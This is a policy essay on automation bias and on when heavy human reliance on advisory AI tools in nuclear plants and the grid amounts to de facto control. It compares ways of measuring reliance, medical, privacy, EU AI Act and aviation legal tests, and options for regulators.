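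In Skitka's crew experiment, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, since people who know about the bias can question a recommendation in front of them but have nothing to question when an alarm is missing. Accountability worked better. Participants made fewer errors of both kinds when Skitka's group told them they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Plant engineers already sign for their decisions, so the benefit for them may depend on whether anyone later reviews their reasoning or only checks the signature.

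Jovchevski and colleagues propose software that deliberately adds friction. One version, which they call a reflection machine, questions the user's decision before accepting it. The other shows defeaters, pieces of information that would undermine the recommendation if they were true. EPRI's TroubleBot already does something similar by listing refuting evidence beside the supporting evidence. But the same model usually produces both lists. If it has misdiagnosed the fault, it may miss the refuting evidence that matters, and an engineer could reasonably take a short list of objections as a sign that the recommendation is sound.

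## When reliance becomes control, with measures and legal tests

A tool has de facto control, meaning that its output determines what people do, if the engineer would let its bad recommendations through instead of stopping them. This is true even in months when its advice is sound. Frequent agreement doesn't show who has control, since a careful engineer and a good tool will usually reach the same answer.

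A recommendation supplies an action, whereas a gauge leaves that choice to the operator. This difference helps answer the objection that if reliance can amount to control, ordinary instruments have control too. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on a valve light and a water-level gauge, but nobody thinks the gauge was running the reactor. Regulators still treat instruments strictly when operators have little else to go on, which is why the NRC's top grade for accident monitoring covers the readings operators need for credited manual actions.

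How an organisation uses software matters as much as the software itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the US Army manages its Patriot missile system with how the Navy manages AEGIS, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology very differently depending on doctrine, training and certification. It also describes a case without AI, in which faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The software had no power to prosecute, but people accepted its figures despite substantial contrary evidence. A review of a tool at purchase therefore can't establish who will be in control three years later.

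### What an approval needs to be a check

A person's approval can be an independent check only if the person has time, other information, competence and freedom to refuse.

*Time* is the easiest to test because a manager needs only arithmetic. If an engineer receives 20 recommendations a day and a proper check of the raw data takes 40 minutes for each, checking them all would take more than 13 hours. The engineer must be approving some of them unchecked, whatever the procedure requires.

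*Other information* has to reach the approver without passing through the tool. The raw vibration readings meet this condition, but a summary written by the tool does not. An oil sample is better than the readings because a faulty vibration sensor cannot affect it.

*Competence* means that the approver could do the analysis without the tool, at least roughly. It can fade unnoticed. Many of today's approvers learned the work before the software arrived. Engineers who join later and have never read a vibration spectrum will hold the same job title but be less able to object.

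*Freedom to refuse* depends on how burdensome refusing is. If accepting a recommendation takes one click, while refusing it takes a written justification and an argument with the planner over a repair slot, the engineer's freedom is only formal. Grid operators face a similar burden when they doubt a contingency analysis, since their company must be ready to explain to an auditor why nobody acted on it.

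All four conditions are necessary. An expert with complete data and full authority still can't check the software's advice in ten seconds. But meeting all four doesn't guarantee a check. In the engine-fire experiments, pilots followed the software even with contrary evidence in front of them. The conditions establish only whether a check was possible, so whether one happened has to be measured.

### Two control rooms with the same acceptance rate

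The share of recommendations that staff accept is the easiest figure for a plant to collect, but it is nearly useless for judging whether reliance has become control. Suppose two control rooms each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and each accepts 99% of them. Room A rejects exactly the 10 wrong ones, while Room B rejects 10 sound ones and accepts all the wrong ones.

| | Room A | Room B |
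|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted | 990 of 990 | 980 of 990 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 99% | 99% |

The software has de facto control in Room B but not in Room A. Room B's managers could point out that their staff overrule the tool 1% of the time, exactly as often as it is wrong.

A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that operators are checking the advice either. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Doctors who dismiss nearly every alert may be checking them as little as people who accept every one.

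The useful measure is how often people accept wrong advice, reported alongside the share of sound advice they reject. On the first measure alone, a crew that rejected all advice would get a perfect score.

Unfortunately, the useful figure is hard to learn when errors are rare. If the true chance of accepting a wrong recommendation is p, the chance of accepting none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

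p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Room A's crew caught all 10 wrong recommendations that year, but at 95% confidence its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. A crew that misses one wrong recommendation in four could have caught all 10 by luck. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 wrong recommendations without a miss, or about six years at Room A's pace, and the plant may well have replaced the software by then.

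The pump case has the same problem. In one version, the engineer had accepted the last 200 recommendations, which puts the overall acceptance rate above 98.5% with 95% confidence. But if 1% of the tool's advice is wrong, only about two of the 200 were wrong. Accepting both shows, at the same confidence level, only that the engineer accepts wrong advice more than about 22% of the time.

All of this assumes that someone eventually learns which recommendations were wrong. Even if a pump runs for seven more months, the advice to wait may still have been wrong, because the bearing may have been days from failing when a mechanic replaced it. If the engineer overrules the tool and repairs the pump early, nobody finds out whether it would have lasted. The plant can recover some of this information by examining each bearing it removes.

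### Planted errors, override logs and first estimates

A plant that can't wait for enough real errors can create test errors. Airport security software does this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. The software then tells the screener that the weapon was not real, and supervisors can see how many of these fake weapons each screener finds.

Suppose a utility slips 60 wrong recommendations a year into its engineers' queue, and the engineers accept six. The measured acceptance rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. That interval is wide, but one based on ten real errors would be much wider.

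The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. An engineer who invents a wrong recommendation will probably invent one that other engineers can spot, so it is better to reuse the tool's own past mistakes. Planting errors also changes the behavior being measured, because people look harder when there is more to find. Sixty extra errors raise the share of wrong advice in the queue from 1% to nearly 7%. In a 2005 laboratory version of baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of images, but only about 7% of targets that appeared in half of them. The test will therefore probably make the engineers look more vigilant than they normally are. The utility must also withdraw each planted error as soon as someone accepts it, before it becomes a work order. Planting errors in a control room during a real event would be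 reckless, so operators would have to take such tests on a simulator.

Override logs are a cheaper measure of reliance. A useful log records how long each decision took, whether the person opened the raw data, the reason for any refusal and what the equipment did afterwards. Such logs can show that no check took place more reliably than they can show that one did. Someone who accepted a recommendation after eight seconds without opening the data did not check it, but someone who took five minutes with the data open may have been checking it or may have been interrupted by a phone call.

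Logs can also make reliance worse. In most, engineers must give a reason only when they reject a recommendation, so rejecting takes more work than accepting. Requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances would reduce that difference and show whether engineers can explain why they agreed.

A third measure needs neither deception nor wrong advice. The engineer writes down an estimate before seeing the tool's, then a final one afterwards. Psychologists call the result the weight of advice:

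weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

An engineer who first estimates that the bearing will last three months, sees the tool's estimate of seven and settles on six has moved three quarters of the way to the tool's figure, a weight of 0.75. A weight near 1 in case after case shows that the tool's number replaces the engineer's. This may be sensible if the tool is much more accurate, so the weight measures influence, not error. Deciding first also helps prevent over-reliance, so the engineer is probably more careful during the measurement than in ordinary work.

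### "Rely primarily" in US medical law

Several fields of law outside energy have had to decide when advice becomes more than advice. Each test described here uses a proxy for how often people accept wrong advice instead of measuring it directly.

The US test for medical software comes closest to the four conditions of a real approval. In December 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, exempting it from device regulation. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration, sets out the four criteria the software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines, and must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional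 "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily on" the recommendation.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published new guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026 and reissued it on January 29. To satisfy the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software, which inputs it needs, how they built and validated it, and what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. In the FDA's examples of exempt software, the intended users have enough time and training to assess the basis of the advice. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review that basis. The guidance covers time, information and competence, but contains much less on whether a hospital makes it awkward for doctors to disagree with the software.

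Under the test, software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis is subject to oversight even if it uses only ordinary medical records, because the alarm gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. A small change in a product can alter the result. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack can be exempt, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

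The FDA's test misses a program that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms and recent treatment. Strictly, a single recommendation fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A busy doctor could accept every suggestion unread without changing the program's legal status, because that status depends on what the developer intended. The guidance also cites only one source, a 2004 conference paper, for its claim that urgency increases automation bias. The claim is plausible, but one paper is thin support for a rule that decides which products are regulated.

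### "Draws strongly" in the SCHUFA ruling

European privacy law has a test that depends on what people do with the output. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether a credit score could be such a decision.

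In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA passed negative information about her to the lender. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method in broad terms but kept the details and weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Makers of advisory software for nuclear plants make much the same argument.

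The Court rejected the argument. It held that producing the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it and it plays a "determining role" in granting credit. A low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court added that treating the score as a preparatory step would leave a gap in the law. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. Treating the score as the decision also satisfied the "solely" requirement, since no person took part in the calculation.

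The ruling covers the credit score that a bank clerk formally approves or rejects. It applies only to decisions about people, and its reach is uncertain even for credit. The Court set no threshold for "strongly", so a lender that treats the score as one influential factor among several can argue that the ruling doesn't apply. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, noted that the conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behaved. That finding came from the German court that referred the case.

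"In almost all cases" is also an acceptance rate, and it has the weakness that Rooms A and B share. A bank that investigated every low-scoring applicant and found nearly all of them unable to pay would have the same rate as a bank that never investigated. This matters less for the GDPR's purpose, because the applicant needs an explanation of the score either way, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator trying to distinguish careful engineers from careless ones.

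### "Safety component" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that developers intend as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on July 24, 2026, changed the definition of a safety component and the Act's timetable. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

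The duties for these infrastructure systems were due to start in August 2026 and will now start on December 2, 2027. Systems already in service by then are exempt until their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

Once a system is classified as high-risk, the Act deals with reliance directly. Article 14 requires developers to design for human oversight. The people who oversee the system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", and to disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions cover most of the four conditions, but they apply only after classification, which depends mainly on other factors.

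The main legal test is the developer's stated purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text from May, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not help a developer whose marketing promotes them. A customer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. A plant that bought a tool as a second opinion and later let it set repair dates might have done this, but the Commission is still preparing separate guidance on the point.

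The Act also exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Software can qualify by performing only a preparatory task. "Materially influencing" is close to a reliance test, but the developer applies it before there are any users to observe. The exemption also leaves room for the argument, which failed in the SCHUFA case, that the software merely prepares a decision someone else makes.

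Under the European Commission's draft examples for the power grid, the same product could fit descriptions of both high-risk and non-high-risk software. *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission's web page of these examples, classifies software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them "so that they are checked by the human operator".

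The test also misses software that warns a control centre of an impending outage. The Commission reasons that such software "only enriches the decision-making options" of the operators, and that a wrong warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning accounts for false alarms but not missing ones. In 2003 FirstEnergy's alarm program did not cause any line to touch a tree, but operators believed the grid was normal because they received no alarms. Another draft example, a forecast of grid imbalances, falls outside the test because it lacks a direct link to harm, although the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability. These examples predate the July amendment, whose clause on software whose failure would endanger health and safety might bring some of them back into scope.

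### Misleading displays in aviation

Aviation regulators base their requirements on how much harm a failure could cause. Under US rules for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes to mean a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Less severe failures may be more frequent. The worst effect that flight software could have determines how strict its development process must be.

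Losing information and receiving false information count as separate failures, and false information is often worse. FAA guidance on cockpit displays illustrates this with attitude, the aircraft's angle to the horizon. If both pilots lose their main attitude displays, the failure is "major", because they still have a standby instrument. If both displays show a misleading attitude, the failure is "catastrophic", because the pilots may fly into the ground by following them. A misleading attitude on only one display falls in between, because the other display and the standby instrument will disagree with it. The rating therefore takes account of independent information, but not of how often pilots use it.

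This approach assumes reliance instead of measuring it, which avoids the problem of rare errors. A display needs a high rating from its first day if following it could kill people. However, developers must then meet demanding standards even for displays that pilots would seldom follow blindly. Testing alone also could not prove that a neural network was safe enough. For a long record with no errors, the earlier formula gives a limit of roughly 3 ÷ n, so showing that dangerous errors occur no more than once in ten million hours would take about 30 million hours without one.

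The ratings cover equipment on the aircraft, but not software that pilots consult elsewhere. In October 2004 a Boeing 747 cargo jet crashed on take-off from Halifax, Canada, killing all seven people on board. Canadian investigators concluded that the crew had probably calculated the take-off settings with a laptop program, which the ratings do not cover, using the aircraft's weight from the previous flight. The program's answer was correct for that weight, but the aircraft was now much heavier, and the crew did not notice that the thrust and speeds were far too low.

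### The deferred pump repair under each test

None of these laws governs pump repairs at US reactors, but their reasoning can be applied to the repair the engineer agreed to postpone. Only the SCHUFA reasoning could lead to different answers for the engineer who accepted everything in four minutes and the engineer who studied the readings and overruled the tool one time in ten.

| Test | Does it cover the pump tool? | What mainly decides the answer |
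|---|---|---|
| US medical software | Probably | The kind of data the tool analyses |
| SCHUFA | No, unless extended beyond decisions about people | How often engineers follow the tool |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | The stated purpose and the plant's other safeguards |
| Aviation | Yes, at a grade that varies | The harm that wrong advice could do |

The tool would probably fail the first criterion of the medical test, whatever the engineer's habits, because a vibration recording is a signal much like a heart trace. A vendor could try to avoid this by feeding the tool only one overall vibration figure from each routine test, since the FDA generally does not count isolated readings such as routine vital signs as a pattern. The tool would still give only one recommendation where two were reasonable, repairing now or waiting, but the vendor could show both in ranked order. The remaining criterion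 is whether the engineer could review the basis of the advice. A decision about a seven-month delay is not urgent, so a well-documented tool might pass even at a plant that allowed four minutes for each review.

The SCHUFA ruling does not apply to a decision about a pump because it concerns people's privacy rights. If a regulator applied its reasoning anyway, accepting 200 recommendations in a row would surely count as "drawing strongly" on the tool, and the tool's advice would itself be the decision to postpone. The engineer who overrules one recommendation in ten is harder to classify, because 90 per cent may or may not be "almost all cases" and the engineer could be checking every recommendation.

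A European plant could point to the Commission's draft examples, which exclude predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines. The Commission reasons that such software is one precaution among several and that other safety systems work without it. That reasoning weakens if the plant stops inspecting the pump. The July amendment also supports the opposite view, because wrongly advising that work on an emergency pump can wait could endanger people. A plant that installed the tool in 2026 would have little reason to settle the question soon, because the duties would apply only after a significant design change.

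The systems that monitor vibration in helicopter gearboxes are a close equivalent to the pump tool. When an operator wants to use such a system to replace or change an accepted maintenance task, FAA guidance grades it by the harm its failure could cause. For the pump tool, the question is what would happen if it reported a failing bearing as sound and nobody noticed. Losing one emergency pump is serious but survivable, because the plant has at least one more. But the same model probably monitors the other pumps too, so a flaw that hides a failing bearing in one could hide it in all of them. The tool would then need the stricter grade that aviation gives to a false reading on both pilots' displays.

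## Should regulators treat heavy reliance as control?

An AI tool that advises engineers on emergency pumps can enter service at a US plant without outside review, while a new method of safety calculation for the same plant usually needs the NRC's approval. Someone who finds this inconsistent might argue as follows:

1. Safety depends on what determines an action, whoever formally takes it.
2. Advice that people rely on heavily determines what they do.
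3. Regulators review, in advance, the functions that determine safety-significant actions.
4. So regulators should also review heavily relied-on advice about such actions before plants use it.

The conclusion asks only for review. Calling the advice "control" would go further, because the law attaches other duties to that word.

Hardly anyone in the industry wants AI to run reactors alone. Zhao, a researcher quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), said the industry was not going to let AI "take control" of reactors. In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, Craig Primer of Idaho National Laboratory wanted to limit what AI may control by itself and have people make any decision that could have serious consequences. Neither statement settles the dispute over advisory AI, which is about when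 a person who approves a recommendation has really made the decision.

NRC staff consider the present rules generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification, according to the NRC's page on preparing for the technology. Dennis, the NRC data scientist, called existing engineering and human-factors principles a "perfect starting point" for anyone planning to use AI in "a regulated function", Nextgov reported, but the pump adviser does not perform a regulated function. In 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the NRC published a set of shared principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which they said contained neither requirements nor guidance. Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* therefore draws too strong a contrast, at least with Britain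 and Canada, when it complains that the United States, unlike other nuclear powers, has not updated its rules for AI in nuclear plants.

### Protection systems and the advice that can weaken them

One objection to treating heavy reliance as control is that regulators already deal with bad advice by ensuring that the protection system works, so they do not need to review everything that might influence operators. The harm from a bad decision depends partly on equipment that works regardless of that decision. If an adviser recommends a poor feedwater setting and an operator follows it, the protection system trips the reactor, and the owner loses some days of output. The objection is a good one for most advice about running the plant in normal conditions.

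The protection system and emergency pumps are a weaker safeguard against maintenance errors, because they need maintenance too. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), of the Halden research programme in Norway, draws his main dividing line around the control loop, meaning the functions, operators included, that directly influence the plant's state in real time. He puts maintenance software outside the loop and expects human oversight to be easier there because engineers have more time. But he also warns that maintenance can leave latent failures, faults that stay hidden until someone needs the equipment.

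A shared tool can cause the same latent failure in several pieces of equipment. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000. Suppose instead that the same AI tool monitors both pumps, and that on one occasion in 1,000 a flaw in the tool has let bearing wear go undetected until neither pump will start. The chance of losing both pumps rises elevenfold, to about 11 in 10,000, while each pump's own failure rate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%. The owner tracks pump failures under the Maintenance Rule but would need tens of thousands of starts to detect the increase in each pump's rate.

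Plants have defences against shared faults. Many drive one emergency pump with steam and others with electric motors, and they stagger tests so that one crew does not repeat a mistake on every pump in a day. Risk models also include an allowance for failures with a common cause, but analysts estimate it from past failures, nearly all of which happened before one program could advise on every pump.

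Advice about non-safety equipment can matter too. The three regulators gave the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a reactor's turbine plant and identifies work the owner can cut. If the cuts cause more spurious turbine trips, the reactor also trips more often, and each reactor trip places a demand on the safety systems. The effects of bad advice about safety and non-safety equipment multiply. If reduced turbine maintenance doubled the number of trips at the plant with the flawed pump tool, a trip with no working pump would become 22 times as frequent, though still rare.

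The power grid has fewer backstops than a reactor. Its automatic devices mostly protect equipment. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line saves the line but pushes its power onto neighbouring ones, and the schemes that stop a collapse in frequency do so by cutting off customers. Because the last defence against a large blackout is to cause a smaller one, the case for reviewing advice in advance is stronger on the grid than in a reactor control room, although no grid rule requires such review. Nuclear plants also depend on the grid, and the 2003 blackout shut down nine US reactors, all safely.

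The claim that safety depends on what determines an action holds best when no independent system would correct the action, or when the action affects the independent system itself, as the deferred pump repair does.

### Agreement, good advice and an unknown failure rate

Whether heavily relied-on advice determines what people do depends on what "heavily" means. A careful engineer with a good tool may accept nearly every recommendation but would still reject a wrong one, so the advice does not determine what the engineer does. If heavy reliance means that engineers would accept wrong recommendations too, the claim is true almost by definition, but when a plant buys the tool, a regulator cannot observe whether its engineers would do so.

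Supporters of review can cite the three regulators, who noted that reactor operators learn to trust their panels because the instruments are predictable and operators can usually compare one with another. Most modern AI systems offer no such insight into how they reach an answer. Users may second-guess all of the output, or they may trust it so completely that "human verification is effectively bypassed" and the person stops being an effective backup. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes the intended arrangement, in which a person validates the output and makes the decision. Experiments with pilots and radiologists suggest that this arrangement often fails when the advice is wrong, but nobody has shown this for licensed reactor crews.

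Relying fully on the tool can also be safer. If engineers working alone wrongly postpone 30 repairs in 1,000 decisions, and the tool would wrongly postpone only 10, a regulator who made them rely on it less could cause more pump failures.

But the comparison depends on the figure of 10, which someone has to establish. The three regulators wrote that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. A plant can count how often a tool was wrong on old cases, but it cannot easily turn that count into a failure probability for conditions those cases did not include. The regulators also thought that testing alone could not give much assurance, because complex software has too many internal states. Bye points out that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around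 one in a million. Demonstrating such a rate by testing would take about three million correct answers in a row.

A supporter of review can argue that plants should not depend on a component whose failure rate nobody can state. An opponent can answer that reviewers could not state it either, so a review would add paperwork without showing how reliable the component is. Regulators responded by looking for assurance in the rest of the system, for example by having conventional software limit what the AI can output, or by making sure that an independent system can cope if the AI fails. An advisory tool on a laptop has neither safeguard, only the engineer and whatever inspections the plant still does. A useful review would therefore have to examine the engineer's time, data and competence along with the software.

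### Procedures, experts and what regulators already review

Plant staff rely heavily on procedures and expert advice without calling either one control. An emergency crew follows its written procedures step by step, and a maintenance planner may accept whatever an experienced vibration specialist recommends. If this reliance is acceptable, it is not obvious why reliance on software should be treated differently.

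Emergency procedures support the case for reviewing advisory AI, because regulators could review them without calling them control. After Three Mile Island, groups of reactor owners wrote general guidelines for these procedures, NRC staff reviewed the guidelines, and plants used them to write their own procedures. Plant owners now have to consider whether a change to those procedures needs approval under 50.59.

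The way the NRC regulates human experts weakens the case for prior approval of each AI tool. The vibration specialist has no NRC licence, and the agency does not approve the specialist's advice. Section 50.120 of its regulations requires the plant to have a systematic training programme for its engineering support staff, which the NRC can inspect. Regulators review protection systems and emergency procedures in advance, but for expert judgement they mostly check how the plant prepares its experts. By analogy, an owner would have to show a sound method for choosing, testing and rechecking AI advisers, and the NRC would not examine every one.

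Bye also thinks the requirements for showing that a system is safe should not depend on the technology inside it. By that principle, regulators should not treat a machine-learning adviser more strictly than an ordinary program that gives the same advice to the same people, or more leniently because a person remains involved. Bye asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" but does not answer the question.

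A human expert's bad habits affect one plant, or a few, and colleagues can ask the expert to explain them. But a software vendor can change a program's answers for all its customers with one update. The three regulators warned that earlier confirmation of a system's performance can quickly become obsolete if the system adapts to new data.

Regulators also have reason to examine advisory tools because of the role human reviewers play. The NRC's *Me, Myself, and AI*, the programme of a session at the agency's 2026 conference, lists a talk on how a human in the loop "enables faster deployment". If a tool enters service faster because a person reviews its advice, that reviewer performs a safety function. A regulator who accepts the reviewer in place of a technical examination of the tool has good reason to ask whether the reviewer can perform that function.

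The three regulators went some way towards this conclusion for advice in the control room. They considered a plant that wants an AI system to help operators make decisions, and found no specific standards for it. They thought a regulator could reasonably expect the plant to identify the most suitable existing standards, on subjects such as control rooms and software safety, work out where they do not fit, and reduce the remaining risk. An owner in the United States might have to do this if the system affected a task in the safety analysis, but not for the pump adviser.

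### What a legal test of reliance would change

If a regulator decides to treat heavily relied-on advice as control, it needs a rule for identifying heavy reliance, and the most obvious rules work badly.

Reliance on an advisory tool grows after purchase, so a review on the first day would find that engineers still check its output. If a rule applied later, once engineers had come to depend on the tool, the tool's legal status would change although nobody had altered the software, and the plant might have to withdraw it just when its engineers were least able to work without it. Any such rule would need a long transition, during which the reliance that regulators considered unacceptable would continue.

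A numerical threshold would invite token overrides. If a tool counted as control once staff accepted more than 95% of its recommendations, a plant that accepted 990 out of 1,000 could avoid the rule by rejecting another 40. The easiest recommendations to reject are the ones that matter least, such as a suggested date for repainting a tank. This could happen without managers intending to evade the rule, since a monthly chart of acceptance rates with a red line at 95% would probably be enough to cause it. The SCHUFA test of whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score sets no number, but a plant's lawyers would still advise it to keep a record of disagreements with the tool.

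Review also has a safety downside. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Lauderdale, told Axios that he saw no way to expand nuclear power without generative AI to increase what the workforce can do. He sells such software, but Axios also reported a shortage of engineers, and a plant without AI may have a backlog of unexamined vibration data rather than the careful specialist critics imagine. Slider and Voelsing, speaking for the Nuclear Energy Institute, saw large value in uses that need no NRC approval. Some of the benefit comes from finding faults sooner. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes work at Argonne National Laboratory that combines a diagnostic program called PRO-AID with generative AI to help operators understand faults and respond faster.

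Suppose, for illustration, that a monitoring tool would prevent one emergency pump failure per reactor every 20 years. Across 94 reactors, that is about 4.7 failures a year, so an 18-month review would allow about seven failures that the tool would have prevented. If the review had a one-in-ten chance of finding a serious flaw, the flaw would have to cause more than about 70 failures for the review to prevent more failures, on average, than it allowed. However, this calculation treats all failures as equally harmful. Two pumps that fail together at one plant do much more harm than seven that fail at separate plants, each with a working spare, and a flaw in a shared tool tends to make pumps fail together.

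Owners have strong reasons to avoid bad tools, since an unplanned shutdown is expensive. But Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, warn that AI laboratories are investing directly in the nuclear providers that will power their data centres, and that the resulting conflicts of interest may compromise those providers' safety culture. Their warning concerns investment in power supply and is not evidence that any plant has bought an unsafe AI adviser. Still, an owner whose investor also sells AI would be a poor choice as the only judge of whether its engineers rely too much on AI.

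### The same wrong answer at many plants

Plant-by-plant review cannot detect errors that plants share because they use the same AI system. One assistant, NIVA, is now available to nearly every US reactor. World Nuclear News reports that it uses one family of models, FERMI, to find documents for all its users. Constellation, an early user, generates about a third of US nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

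Engineers at 50 plants might face the same question, such as whether a certain vibration pattern in a common type of pump can wait for the next outage. If each plant decides alone, with an independent 5% chance of getting it wrong, 2.5 plants make the mistake on average, and ten or more do so less than once in 3,000 questions.

Now give all 50 the same assistant. It answers wrongly on one question in 100, and 60% of engineers accept a wrong answer. (For simplicity, assume that they make no mistakes when the assistant is right.)

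| | Engineers alone | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given plant is wrong | 5% | 0.6% |
| Average number of plants wrong | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Chance that about 30 plants are wrong together | Practically zero | 1% |

Each plant that evaluates the assistant will correctly find that it reduces mistakes. The 1% chance of 30 simultaneous mistakes does not appear in any single plant's evaluation, and a 50.59 evaluation covers only one plant's safety analysis. The three regulators noted the potential for common-cause failure in AI deployed across multiple reactor facilities when they discussed systems that help to design or maintain safety equipment.

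Thirty mistakes at separate plants do not combine into one accident, but it still matters that they happen together. A heatwave or a regional blackout would demand emergency equipment at several sites on the same day. Mistakes shared by many plants are also harder to correct. In 2022 France had about a dozen reactors offline because of one kind of cracking in their pipework, and became a net importer of electricity for the first time in more than 40 years. If a fleet-wide error in maintenance advice were discovered, regulators might have to choose between leaving suspect pumps in service and shutting many reactors during a period of high demand.

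Scale helps to expose errors too. A flaw that would cause a visible failure once in 50 years at one plant would cause about one a year across 50 plants, and the vendor could then correct it everywhere, provided someone connects the failures. If NIVA's search of past events ranks the relevant report too low for anyone to notice, every plant that depends on it will miss the same warning, much as operators at Three Mile Island did not learn in time about the valve failure at Davis-Besse. An engineer who searched by keyword, or remembered the event, might have found the report. Plants could preserve some variety in how they search by keeping the older tools available and having someone use them on important questions.

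The industry oversees NIVA collectively. According to Austin's presentation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sponsors the project, EPRI manages it, and an oversight committee has members from both bodies, the Nuclear Energy Institute and five operators, including Ontario Power Generation in Canada. The committee is better placed than any single plant to notice a shared error. But its members are also the assistant's sponsors, its developers' partners and its customers, and the NRC is not listed among them.

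Regulators can already review a method or product once for many plants. A vendor submits a topical report describing it in general terms, and if the NRC's staff approve the report, each plant only has to show that the approved conditions fit its own case. Dennis mentioned early sharing of draft topical reports among the steps that had helped the agency with AI so far. Submitting a report is voluntary, however, and the supplier of a non-safety tool gains little from doing so unless its customers or the regulator ask for an approved report.

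### Five ways to treat the deferred pump repair

The standby pump with the worn bearing gives a concrete way to compare what regulators could do. How many bad postponements reach the pump depends on three quantities:

bad postponements = wrong recommendations × share that engineers accept × share that later checks miss

For the tool that gives 10 wrong recommendations in 1,000, three bad postponements a year remain if engineers accept 60% of the wrong recommendations and later tests or inspections miss half of those accepted. None of these figures comes from measurement. Each option changes a different part of the calculation.

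| Option | Review before the tool enters service | Effect on the pump decision |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | The owner's own screening | None until a failure or an inspection reveals the problem |
| Rating by the harm if wrong | Stricter testing, because the tool covers emergency pumps | Fewer wrong recommendations |
| Graded review | NRC attention in proportion to several factors | Depends on the grade and on whether the owner must submit anything |
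| Conditions of use | The owner sets out drills and independent checks | Engineers accept fewer errors, and later checks catch more |
| Full treatment as control | The standards for safety-related systems | The plant probably does without the tool |

Under the present rules, the owner installs the tool after its own screening, and the three bad postponements continue unless an inspector happens to challenge one. Keeping these rules costs nothing extra and lets owners adopt useful tools quickly, but the NRC working group did not favour this option.

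**Rating by worst-case harm.** A regulator would grade the tool by the worst result of following its advice, as aviation authorities do for displays. The pump adviser would receive a high grade from its first day, and token overrides would not lower it. If the extra testing halved the tool's errors, bad postponements would fall from 3 to 1.5. But engineers tend to check a better tool less. If they began to accept 90% of the remaining errors, bad postponements would rise to 2.25, and half the benefit would be lost.

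The rating also works poorly for a general assistant. A tool such as NIVA can answer questions about an emergency pump or a training course, so its worst possible result is very bad even though its typical result is trivial. A regulator would have to rate each use instead of the product. Bye gives the example of software that searches operating experience. He sees no regulatory concern when engineers use it offline to look for improvements, but if a plant connects it to a system that advises operators during an event, he would treat it like any other advisory system inside the control loop.

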